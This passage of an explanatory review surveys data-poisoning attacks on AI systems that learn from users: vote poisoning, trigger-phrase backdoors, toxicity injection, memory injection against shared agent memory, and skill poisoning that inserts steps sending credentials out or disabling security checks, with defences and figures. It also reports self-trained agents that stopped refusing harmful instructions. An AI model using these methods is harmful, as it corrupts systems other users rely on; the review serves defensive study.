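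The result also depends on the training method. Hilel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO, a common preference-tuning method that learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. They report poisoned choices in 11% of forced-choice answers and 5% of free answers. The 11% is far below KTO's 51%, although they call the results comparable.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited success with DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make a model express hostility to AI. It suggests this may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which the model can learn without becoming likely to write the preferred answer. If the probability of a false answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while that of the true answer hardly changes, the false answer becomes about a thousand times more likely relative to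 the true one, but users will still almost never see it.

Finally, the feedback logs in *LLM Hypnosis* were simulated. A script assembled the dataset and assigned the votes, and all 200 poisoned examples went into training. A real operator might discard prompts that ask for a random choice, remove near-duplicates, train on only a sample of its feedback or limit how much any one account can contribute. Many operators also train a reward model on the votes and then use it to train the chatbot, as Meta did with its heart emoji. The attacker's votes would then have to change which responses the reward model scores highly before they could affect the chatbot. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. Their experiments show that votes on contrived conversations can teach a model something specific that carries over to ordinary ones, at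 least in a small model that trains on those votes directly.

### Earlier attacks, with and without control of the text

Older attacks show how much it matters whether the attacker can write the training text. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied the stage of training where a model learns from written tasks paired with model answers. As few as 100 poisoned examples could make the model treat a phrase the attacker chose as negative. The attacker supplied both the tasks and the answers, so they didn't have to get the model to produce any of the poisoned text.

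Chatbots that train on their own conversations can give users similar power. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) examined a chatbot that its operator periodically retrains on recent dialogues. To avoid reinforcing the chatbot's mistakes, the operator leaves out its replies and trains it to talk like the users. This precaution is sensible, but it also trains the chatbot to imitate any attacker among those users.

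The experiment targeted two chatbots from an earlier generation of technology, the 140-million-parameter DD-BART and a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. Other chatbots simulated ordinary users, and automated agents simulated attackers. For each target, Weeks and colleagues generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, inserted abuse into 1% to 40% of them, and retrained the chatbot on the users' side of the conversations.

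An attacker had to poison a large share of conversations to make the chatbots abusive even to polite users. When 1% of conversations contained abuse, each chatbot gave toxic replies to fewer than 0.25% of polite messages. At 30%, the most effective attack raised this to 22% for DD-BART and 7.6% for BlenderBot. Rude messages drew abuse much more often. Under the same attack, DD-BART answered about 10% of them with abuse when 1% of conversations were poisoned, and 61% when 30% were.

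A trigger word made the attack more efficient. In the poisoned conversations, the attacker said something harmless that included the word, waited for the chatbot's reply, and then said something abusive. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave a toxic reply to 75% of messages containing the trigger word but only 1.3% of polite messages without it. This version largely failed on BlenderBot, perhaps because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen to show empathy and other good qualities. The attack worked on BlenderBot when the attacker used a more repetitive set of insults, which would be easier for an operator to spot.

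Weeks and colleagues then tested several defences that relied on a classifier to recognise toxic language. One removed toxic examples before training, and another also screened the finished chatbot's replies. The attackers responded by swapping words for synonyms until their insults fooled a different, publicly available classifier. The table shows what share of messages containing a trigger drew a toxic reply when 30% of conversations were poisoned.

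| Defence | DD-BART, plain insults | DD-BART, disguised insults | BlenderBot, plain insults | BlenderBot, disguised insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 61.6% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Filter before training | 0.02% | 46.6% | 0.02% | 2.8% |
| Google's Perspective filter before training | 0.7% | 38.7% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Filters before training and on replies | 0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0.2% |

The filters worked almost perfectly against attackers who didn't try to evade them. Against attackers who adapted, they protected BlenderBot well but DD-BART much less so. The disguised insults were weaker even without a filter, but attackers still gained by using them. The test conditions also favoured the defence. The team had trained their own filter on abuse similar to the attackers'. When they trained another filter only on insults, it caught 60% to 70% of the poisoned examples instead of about 96%.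 They also had to make Perspective much stricter than its recommended setting, because it caught only 17% at that setting.

A toxicity filter would do little to stop the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because a sentence about an imaginary animal is not toxic. The operator would have to recognise that the statement was false, or that the user had obtained it in an odd way.

Another early attack is closer to today's chatbots because the attacker supplies only prompts, not votes. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning in which the prompts come from users and a reward model scores the answers. One version of the attack selects prompts whose toxic answers get high scores from the operator's reward model, so training reinforces those answers. Another version adds an optimised prefix to each prompt to control what the model writes. With these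 prompts making up 1% of the data, the toxicity score rose to as much as twice its previous level when a chosen trigger word appeared. How serious that is depends on the starting point, since doubling a very low score still leaves a low score. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that such attacks are potentially inevitable for any system that trains on users' prompts, but this goes well beyond what one set of experiments can establish.

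Users can also exert influence outside training by choosing which questions to ask. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors to vote between pairs of answers. Somebody who wants to promote one model can skew the ranking, even while voting honestly, by asking more questions in the language where that model does best. If developers later reuse those questions to evaluate new models, the bias spreads to their tests.

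### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

The attacker in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiments supplied 200 examples, which made up 10% of the data. How practical the attack would be against a popular chatbot depends largely on whether the number or the share made it work. One determined person could cast 200 votes in an afternoon, but supplying 10% of the chatbot's feedback would take an enormous operation.

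Hilel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately, using the fake financial news. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they mixed these with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

Their explanation is that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other topics. The attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, and a thousand people rating recipes and cover letters do not counteract them.

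The arithmetic of training points the same way. A model learns in steps, and at each step it averages the pushes from a small batch of examples. If η is the learning rate (the size of a step), B is the number of examples in a batch, N is the number of poisoned examples and g is the push from one of them, then in the simplest form of training the total push from the poison is roughly

(η / B) × N × g.

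The formula doesn't include the number of ordinary examples. Adding more of them makes training longer but doesn't weaken any poisoned example. Extra data does dilute the poisoned examples if the operator uses it to make each batch bigger while keeping the number of steps and the learning rate the same. In the extreme case, all the data goes into a single batch, so N / B is the poisoned share of the data and determines the outcome. Hilel and colleagues used an effective batch of 33 examples. Dilution may work better with batches as large as Cursor's, unless the company raises the learning rate to compensate.

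The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

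Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made almost no difference. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The batch size stayed at 32, which fits the arithmetic above.

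One vote probably changes a model less than one poisoned document does, so Souly and colleagues' result does not show that 250 votes can corrupt any chatbot. Their attacker wrote every word of the poisoned text, including the answer the model was to imitate, while a voter has to work with whatever the model produces.

The gibberish trigger was also unusually easy to learn, because the phrase meant nothing to the model beforehand and no other text in the collection contradicted the association. A false claim about the stock market has to compete with a lot that the model already knows. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed them 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and only 32% with 500, although 500 documents were enough to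 plant the gibberish reliably in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

More complicated behaviour can also need more examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a model learned a hidden tool command depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and that no model learned it from fewer than 750. The number needed for a given behaviour may stay roughly constant as the clean data grows, but it is not the same for every behaviour.

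Feedback training also comes after pretraining, near the end of a model's development, so a lesson learned from feedback has less further training to survive before it reaches users. Developers do a lot more training after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish would survive it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that planted behaviour can survive clean later training and that it becomes stronger in larger models. But a system that keeps learning online will also keep receiving honest feedback. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a different poisoned model on clean text, the planted behaviour slowly weakened. A lesson planted through votes might also weaken once the attacker stops voting.

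*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models trained on preference data and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoning. It also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack. This seems to suggest that the share matters more than the number of poisoned examples. But if the total amount of data stays the same, doubling the share also doubles the number, so a result like this cannot show which one matters. Souly and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work in general, which mostly reported the share and did not examine how the mixture of clean and poisoned data affected success.

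For feedback training, the direct evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes mainly from *LLM Hypnosis*, which diluted the poison to about one example in a hundred. The same hundred poisoned examples would make up one in ten thousand in a collection of a million, the size of the one Meta assembled from heart reactions.

The attacker's share of the votes probably matters most when honest users are rating answers to the same question. If thousands of people ask a chatbot about the stock market and upvote accurate answers, their votes counteract the attacker's, and the attacker has to outnumber them. Hardly anybody asks about wags, a small company's refund policy or an obscure software package, so a few hundred votes could be nearly all the feedback the model ever gets on these subjects.

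## Can an operator limit what a few hostile users teach the model?

An operator can limit how far any one example moves the model, limit how many examples each user contributes, or try to find and remove the bad examples. How well these measures work depends on what the attacker can see and how much honest feedback there is on the same subject. Relying on honest feedback to outweigh hostile feedback is a weak defence, since a hundred poisoned examples still worked among 10,000 ordinary ones in *LLM Hypnosis*.

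### One bad input in a hundred

Suppose a system keeps a single number, m, and adjusts it whenever a user sends a value x:

m ← (1 − a)m + a·x.

The learning rate, a, sets how much the newest value counts. With a = 0.1, m moves a tenth of the way towards each new value. Each value might represent how much longer or shorter than a standard length a user likes answers to be. Honest users' values average 0, and nearly all lie between −3 and 3. Attackers supply 1% of the values and always send 100.

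In the long run, m settles around the average input:

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.0.

The learning rate, a, doesn't appear in this result. A smaller a makes m approach 1.0 more slowly and fluctuate less when it gets there, but it doesn't bring the level where m settles any closer to 0. An operator who slows the learning down therefore only delays the change.

Clipping works much better. If the operator treats every value above 3 as 3 and every value below −3 as −3, the attackers' effect falls to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Honest users hardly notice unless their wishes change a lot. If they all began to want a value of 10, m would stop at 3.

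The long-run shift is the attackers' share of the inputs multiplied by the cap, so the operator has to control the share as well. If ten of 1,000 users are hostile and each sends ten values for every one that an honest user sends, the attackers supply 100 of every 1,090 values, or about 9%, and m settles near 0.28 despite the clipping. If the operator accepts only one value per user, m goes back to 0.03. But the operator can only apply that limit per account, so somebody who opens a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as many values. This is presumably why Bursztein's advice to limit any small group's share of the training data covers internet addresses as well as users.

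In a language model, x corresponds to the change that one example makes to billions of weights. Clipping shrinks any change that exceeds a set size. This would stop a single extreme example from doing great damage, but the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* relied on many votes, each of which changed the weights by an ordinary amount in the same direction.

The attacker's share also depends on the subject, so clipping protects popular subjects far better than obscure ones. Attackers might supply 1% of all feedback but 90% of the feedback about wags, the imaginary animals in that experiment. If the model learned about wags separately from everything else, its estimate would settle at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, almost at the cap.

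### Choosing the moment

The figure of 0.03 is an average over time, but users get whatever the system has learned at the moment of release. Suppose an operator releases m after 1,000 clipped inputs, ten of them hostile, with a = 0.1. If the ten arrive at the very end, m at release is about

3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 1.95.

That is 65 times the long-run average, from the same number of hostile inputs. With a = 0.01 it would be 0.29, so a slower learning rate does help against an attacker who can choose when to send those inputs. An operator who trains on a fixed dataset can shuffle it first, which removes the attacker's control over timing.

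In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied attacks of this kind on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an input to choose between two labels. The tasks included telling spam from wanted mail and a handwritten 1 from a 7. The attacker knew the training method, the defences, and all 400 examples in the stream and their order, and could rewrite a limited number of the examples. Attacks that exploited the order generally did more damage than those that ignored it or only flipped labels.

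The best point in the stream to attack depended on the learning rate. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, and only the final classifier mattered, attackers concentrated on the end of the stream. When it fell quickly, they attacked at the start, because later examples could hardly change the classifier. Classifiers with fast-falling rates were the most vulnerable, perhaps because they depended heavily on a few early examples.

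Making the classifier err throughout its lifetime was harder than making it err only at the end. The most effective method overall was to use part of the attack budget early to teach the classifier the wrong lesson, and the rest at intervals to reinforce it.

Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no single version of the model depends heavily on a few inputs. One such method, which they did not test, is to use the average of recent versions instead of the latest one. In the running example, averaging m over the last 500 inputs would cut the effect of the late burst from 1.95 to about 0.025. It would also delay learning from honest users, which is a drawback for an operator who chose online learning for its speed.

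No real attacker knows the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) tested how much this limits an attack in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker saw the current model and each new data item, and could alter the item before the model learned from it, but could not see later items. They treated the attack as a control problem. At each step, the attacker used past data to simulate a likely future, planned a series of changes, made only the first, then planned again.

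In one test, the honest data pulled two cluster centres towards −1 and +1, while the attacker tried to drag them out to −3 and +3. The attack was scored on how far it was from this goal and how much data it had altered, with lower scores being better for the attacker. Over 500 steps, the score was 3,643 with no attack and 1,265 for the attacker who planned ahead. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the future did only slightly better, scoring 1,256.

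The planning attacker was tested on ten real datasets and could look 80 steps ahead on seven of them. On all seven, it matched the all-knowing attacker. Attackers who did whatever looked best at each step accomplished little. The effective attackers made large changes early, then smaller ones to hold the model in place.

This suggests that keeping future training data secret gives an operator little protection. However, Zhang and colleagues' attacker could alter every item and read the model's exact state. Chatbot users can do neither, but they can ask questions and see whether the answers have changed. This feedback is still useful, and users get it often if the system updates every few hours. An attacker could ask about wags after each update and stop voting once the false answer appeared.

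### When small pushes add up

In the running example, clipping at 3 also prevents m from going above 3. Most models have no such ceiling. A classifier's weights, for example, can keep growing as small updates accumulate, even if the operator limits the size of each input.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved how little a size limit guarantees for one common kind of linear classifier. An attacker who can insert enough examples can bring the weights as close as they like to a chosen target. If L is the size of the target weights and d is the remaining distance, the number of examples needed is at most about

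C × log(L / d).

The logarithm helps the attacker, because getting within 1% of the target takes at most about twice as many examples as getting within 10%. The constant C grows as the size limit gets tighter, roughly doubling each time the operator halves an already small limit. A tight limit therefore slows the attack but doesn't make it impossible.

Better filters use some knowledge of what honest data looks like. Slab, the strongest filter that Wang and colleagues tested, needs a small set of clean examples that the attacker cannot touch. The operator uses these to calculate the average example of each class, for instance the average 1 and the average 7. The filter then discards any new example that lies too far from its own class's average, measured along the line between the two averages. If the threshold is strict enough, the attacker cannot reach some targets with any number of poisoned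 examples. In experiments, Slab could block the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

The filter also discarded the other 20% to 30% of honest examples, and discarding too much honest data slows the model's learning. In tests where 10% of the stream came from attackers, the model usually made the fewest mistakes when the filter kept 70% or 90% of honest examples. The attacker in these experiments tried to make the classifier wrong in general, so the results do not show that Slab would catch an attack that changes the model's behavior only when a trigger appears.

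Some subjects are also much easier to protect than others. Wang and colleagues compare two artificial tasks, each with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and a limit on the size of inputs. In the easy task, every clean example contains everything the model needs to know. The attacker can cause mistakes on at most 10% of the clean examples, because the next clean example undoes the effect of a poisoned one.

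The hard task has 10,000 features, and each honest example teaches the model about only one of them, while a poisoned example can push all 10,000 slightly in the wrong direction. With such examples, an attacker can almost certainly make the classifier get at least half of the first million clean examples wrong. Tests on real data showed a similar pattern, with few mistakes on a simple medical dataset and many more on film reviews. A chatbot's feedback covers many subjects, so it surely resembles the hard task more than the easy one.

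### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

An experiment can show that a defence stopped certain attacks, but a cleverer attacker may find one that works. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of harm. Earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extended certificates to attackers who watch the model learn and respond to each update.

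Watching the model helps an attacker even in the running example. Again a = 0.1, with clipping at 3 and 1% of inputs from attackers, and the honest values have a standard deviation of 1. The harm is m², the squared error, so mistakes in either direction count. One attacker always sends 3. Another checks m first, then sends 3 if m is above zero and −3 if it is below, to push m further from zero.

| Attacker | Long-run average of m² |
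|---|---|
| None | 0.053 |
| Always sends 3 | 0.058 |
| Pushes m further from zero each time | 0.063 |
| Any attacker within the limits | At most 0.064 |

The attacker who watches m adds about twice as much error as the one who doesn't, even though the hostile inputs average out to zero. An operator who checked only the average input would see nothing wrong.

The last row is a certificate, and the method behind it is simpler than it sounds. Give every possible state of the model a score. For the running estimate, a suitable score is 5.58 × m². Then look for a number B such that, whatever the current state and whatever the attacker sends,

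expected score after the update − score now + harm now ≤ B.

When we add this up over a long series of updates, every score except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total harm is then at most B times the number of updates, plus the starting score. Over a long enough run, the starting score stops mattering and the average harm cannot exceed B. This holds for every attacker strategy, because the argument doesn't depend on which one the attacker uses. Finding a score that makes B small is the hard part. For the running estimate, the best score of this form gives a B of 0.064.

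The guarantee assumes that each input has the same fixed chance of coming from an attacker, and it limits only the average harm over time. Attackers who save their ten inputs for just before a release break that assumption, and the damage they do then may barely affect the average. The operator also has to know roughly what share of the inputs is hostile, because a guarantee certified for 1% doesn't apply if the true share is 5%.

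The method applies in principle to any learning algorithm, but Bose and colleagues could calculate useful limits only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They leave deep learning to future work. Their classifier also shrinks its weights slightly at every step, which limits the weights' size and keeps small changes from adding up indefinitely.

They used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the amount of shrinkage, trading some ordinary performance for a lower limit on harm. They tried three kinds of attack in image tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and the damage always stayed below the certified limit.

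The experiment closest to a chatbot involved a reward model. Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used an existing language model, BERT, without further training, to convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which they reduced to the 30 most informative directions. They then trained a linear model to predict the ratings from these.

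Badly chosen settings left this small reward model vulnerable, according to both the certificates and the attacks. Better settings lowered the certified limit. This is evidence that an operator can make a reward model harder to poison before any attack by choosing its settings well. But the guarantee covers only the final linear layer, not a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores or a system such as OpenClaw-RL that adjusts a language model's own weights.

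The harm in these tests was also general, since the attacker wanted worse predictions on ordinary data. An operator could instead calculate a certificate for a particular subject, but would have to choose the subject in advance, and nobody would have thought to choose wags.

### Testing each example before learning from it

Another approach is to measure what an example does to the model and reject it if the effect is bad. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), proposed a simple version called Reject On Negative Impact. The operator trains one filter without the new example and another with it, and compares their accuracy on messages whose correct labels are known:

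impact = accuracy with the example − accuracy without it.

If the impact is clearly negative, the operator leaves the example out.

The team designed this to counter two attacks meant to make SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter, block legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

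In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain, perhaps the competitor's name and products, and sends spam containing them. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

In a small preliminary test, Reject On Negative Impact caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. The team trained on sets of 20 messages, tested on sets of 50 and averaged the results over five trials. On average, adding one dictionary email made the filter fail to recognise at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while adding an ordinary spam message made it miss at most 4.4 more, so an operator could set a rejection threshold between the two.

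The defence could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explain that a focused attack makes the filter mishandle an email that has not arrived yet, so its effects may not show up on the messages used for testing. In later, larger tests, the defence still stopped every dictionary attack, but it removed only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. It also rejected about 3% of harmless messages and increased training time about a hundredfold.

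The simplest version would take too much computation for a large language model, since an operator can't run a separate round of training for every thumbs up. Testing all of a user's feedback together, or a day's worth, would take less computation. It would also be more sensitive, because a single vote usually has too small an effect to measure.

The other weakness is harder to fix. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a test of general knowledge did not reveal the poisoning. The operator would have needed to ask about wags to catch it. Any test the operator runs after the model learns from users, including a sandbox test, can also miss poisoning that it doesn't specifically check for.

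### Attackers who know the filter

Measuring every example's effect on the model takes a lot of computation, so many defences use data sanitisation, which looks only at the examples themselves and discards those that seem unusual. It works well against careless attackers. Weeks and colleagues tested toxicity filters on chatbots, and the filters worked well until the attackers began disguising their insults.

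Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade data filters. According to Wang and colleagues, these attacks broke several sanitisation defences for models trained on a fixed dataset. A filter has to accept some variety because honest people differ, so an attacker who knows roughly what it accepts can write poisoned examples that pass. If many of these examples also resemble one another, they can look like the views of a small but genuine group of users.

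An attack that works on one kind of learner can fail on another. Wang and colleagues tried one such attack on their online classifiers, and it did badly because it ignored the order in which the model learned. But attacks designed for online learning worked well in the same experiments, so an operator should take little reassurance from that failure.

Keeping the filter's rules secret may help for a while, though an attacker can try different inputs to see which have an effect. Most research in this field therefore assumes that the attacker knows the defence. Real attackers usually know less, so a filter that fails in these studies may still stop many of them.

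Attackers can target defences that learn from hostile input. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning 1% of the training data badly degraded a safety classifier updated from users' attacks.

### Judging the user as well as the vote

An operator can learn very little from one strange vote, because people press the wrong button, misread an answer or have unusual tastes. Thirty strange votes from the same account are much more informative, even if none of them would look suspicious alone.

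Researchers at Meta tested this idea in 2022 with a chatbot that was supposed to learn the difference between safe and toxic language from its users, some of whom deliberately gave it bad examples. Some of the team's methods for separating these "trolls" from the "helpers" judged each example separately, while others judged users, because a troll tends to misbehave repeatedly. The methods that judged users worked best across a variety of settings, and the team found similar results with conversations from a deployed chatbot.

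This is encouraging, and it suits preference feedback because operators already know which account cast each vote. A user who keeps labelling insults as safe stands out because most people agree about which messages are toxic. But it is harder to judge a user who keeps preferring one brand of software, who may be a paid promoter or a satisfied customer.

An attacker can also adapt to a system that judges users. One way is to vote honestly most of the time and save the hostile votes for one subject. This makes the attack slower and more expensive, which helps the operator, particularly against spammers who need to make a profit. Another way is to spread the votes across many accounts. If two hundred accounts each cast one hostile vote, the operator has no history to judge them by, and a cap per user doesn't stop them.

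The operator could respond by monitoring feedback by subject instead of by user. If several new accounts suddenly give similar feedback about a little-known software package, the system could hold it back until established users agree or a person has checked it. But an honest correction might look exactly the same. When a package has a security flaw, the first people to notice may well be a few new users who have never rated an answer before, and a system that held back their feedback would keep recommending the package until someone else confirmed the flaw.

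## How does a bad lesson reach other users and later tasks?

A lesson from one hostile conversation harms somebody else only if three things happen: the system stores it, a later task brings it back, and the model then follows it. If the chances of these steps are s, r and f, each assuming that the step before succeeded, the chance of harm in a given later task is

s × r × f.

An attacker who gets a false record stored 95% of the time may still have little effect. If the record is retrieved in a tenth of later tasks and the model follows it in half of those, the attack works in fewer than 5% of later tasks. A lesson can spread by four routes, and the step most likely to fail differs between them.

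| Route | Stored when | Retrieved when | Followed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Training on the conversation changes the model | Always: every answer uses the weights | The lesson carries over to another user's question |
| Shared memory bank | The agent saves a record of the task | A later question resembles the saved one | The agent imitates the record |
| Shared skills | The system writes the behaviour into a skill | An agent chooses that skill for a task | The agent carries out the harmful step |
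| Imitation | One agent's work stays where others can read it | Another agent opens it | That agent copies the work |

### Shared weights

A lesson stored in a model's weights doesn't have to be retrieved, but the model may not follow it when another user asks an ordinary question. In *LLM Hypnosis*, insecure code carried over to the model's open-ended answers, but the invented animal hardly ever did.

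Training can also change behaviour that nobody gave feedback on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested models that had trained themselves on coding and planning tasks they generated, and all of them became less safe. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run that was checked every ten steps. After training on tasks built around its recent failures, another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. No user had taught these models anything harmful, so the operator's own training may give some help to an attacker who wants a model to refuse less.

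Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release, but a model that keeps learning after release learns whatever behavior its work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares such a model to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

### A memory bank shared between users

Many agents save a record of each task and reread the most similar ones when they get a new task. If all users share the same stored records, one person's records influence the answers other people get.

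*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes MINJA, an attack on agents' memory stores. The attacker has an ordinary account and cannot edit the memory, so they have to get the agent to write the false record.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data are now saved under B. The agent accepts the note, looks up B instead, and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter notes. Each time, the agent retrieves its earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it needs less prompting. Eventually its memory contains normal-looking questions about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When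 a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and may return B's data.

Dong and colleagues tried this on agents that handle health records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. For each attack they mixed 10 or 15 hostile queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the hostile queries produced the false reasoning, and the agents followed it in 76.8% of later questions about the victim. (An earlier version of the paper reported over 95% and, on most datasets, over 70%.) The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time against a shopping agent built on GPT-4o, but only 57% of the time on MIMIC-III, a database of real hospital records. The health and shopping agents did about as well as before on unrelated questions, so a general test would not have exposed the attack.

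In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealised. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records already in it. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
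|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6% to 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The poisoning failed at a different step with each model. The agent running GPT-4o-mini seldom retrieved the poisoned records, because genuine ones matched the question better. The agent running Llama accepted almost all the poisoned records but followed the genuine examples instead. Retrieving more records allowed the poisoned ones to have an effect again.

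The original tests had not used an empty memory either, but their ordinary queries were unrelated to the victim. Two of the six genuine records in the January study were about the victim, which probably explains much of the difference. Honest records about a subject seem to protect it, as honest votes do. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome also depends heavily on the data. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shopping task.

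Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records. That seems right for a patient with a long history, but less so for a new patient. They tested only one pair of patients and used at most four hostile queries, so their low figures are not a reliable estimate for other systems.

One defense against memory poisoning, in which a model scored each new record for trustworthiness and the system stored only those with high scores, worked badly. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with perfect scores, but 54 of them were poisoned.

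*MemPoison* (2026) found that agents were most vulnerable when they stored records intact and less vulnerable when they split them into separate facts. Text from tools or other agents corrupted agents more often than text from users, so giving each user a private memory removes only some of the danger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that saving and retrieving a lot of text helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

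The 31 organisations that tried to poison assistants' memories through "summarize with AI" buttons had to reach each victim separately, because each attempt affected only the assistant of the person who clicked. It is unclear how often they succeeded. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker harming other users through a shared memory bank.

One reason may be that consumer assistants generally keep each user's memories separate. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting lets OpenAI train on conversations rather than sharing memories between users. Shared memory makes more sense inside a hospital or company, where an attack would also be less likely to become public.

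### Skills pooled from many users

A skill can spread further than a memory because the system writes it as a general instruction. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that improves skills using the experience of many OpenClaw users. During the day, each user's agent uploads full records of its tasks, including tool calls and errors. At night, a language model called the evolver compares the successes and failures of everyone who used a skill. It can rewrite the skill, create a new one or change nothing. The system then runs the old and new versions on some of that day's tasks, and if the new one does better, every agent receives it the next day.

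In a test with eight simulated users over six days, the score on search tasks rose from 23% to 35%. Ma and colleagues argue that the shared skills cannot get worse over time, because the system accepts only improvements. This is true only of reliable task completion, which is all the overnight comparison measures. A skill that filled in a spreadsheet correctly and also sent a copy to a stranger might pass.

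Pooling users' conversations makes it harder for one user's odd habit to become a skill, because the evolver looks for patterns that recur. But if a harmful pattern gets through, it reaches everyone. The operator's own evolver will have written the resulting skill, so checking who produced it would reveal nothing suspicious.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, measured how much recurrence an attacker needs. Their attacker contributed altered records of spreadsheet tasks to SkillClaw. The harmful steps included sending credentials to an outside address, deleting source files and switching off security checks, with harmless stand-ins for the real targets. These are the results for one evolver:

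| Hostile records | All records | Trials in which the step entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

As in the voting and pretraining experiments, the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. Across six models acting as the evolver, the attack succeeded in 546 of 600 trials with three hostile records in 30. It was most effective when the records presented the harmful step as the reason the task had succeeded. When the same step appeared without that explanation, it entered the skill in only eight of 25 trials.

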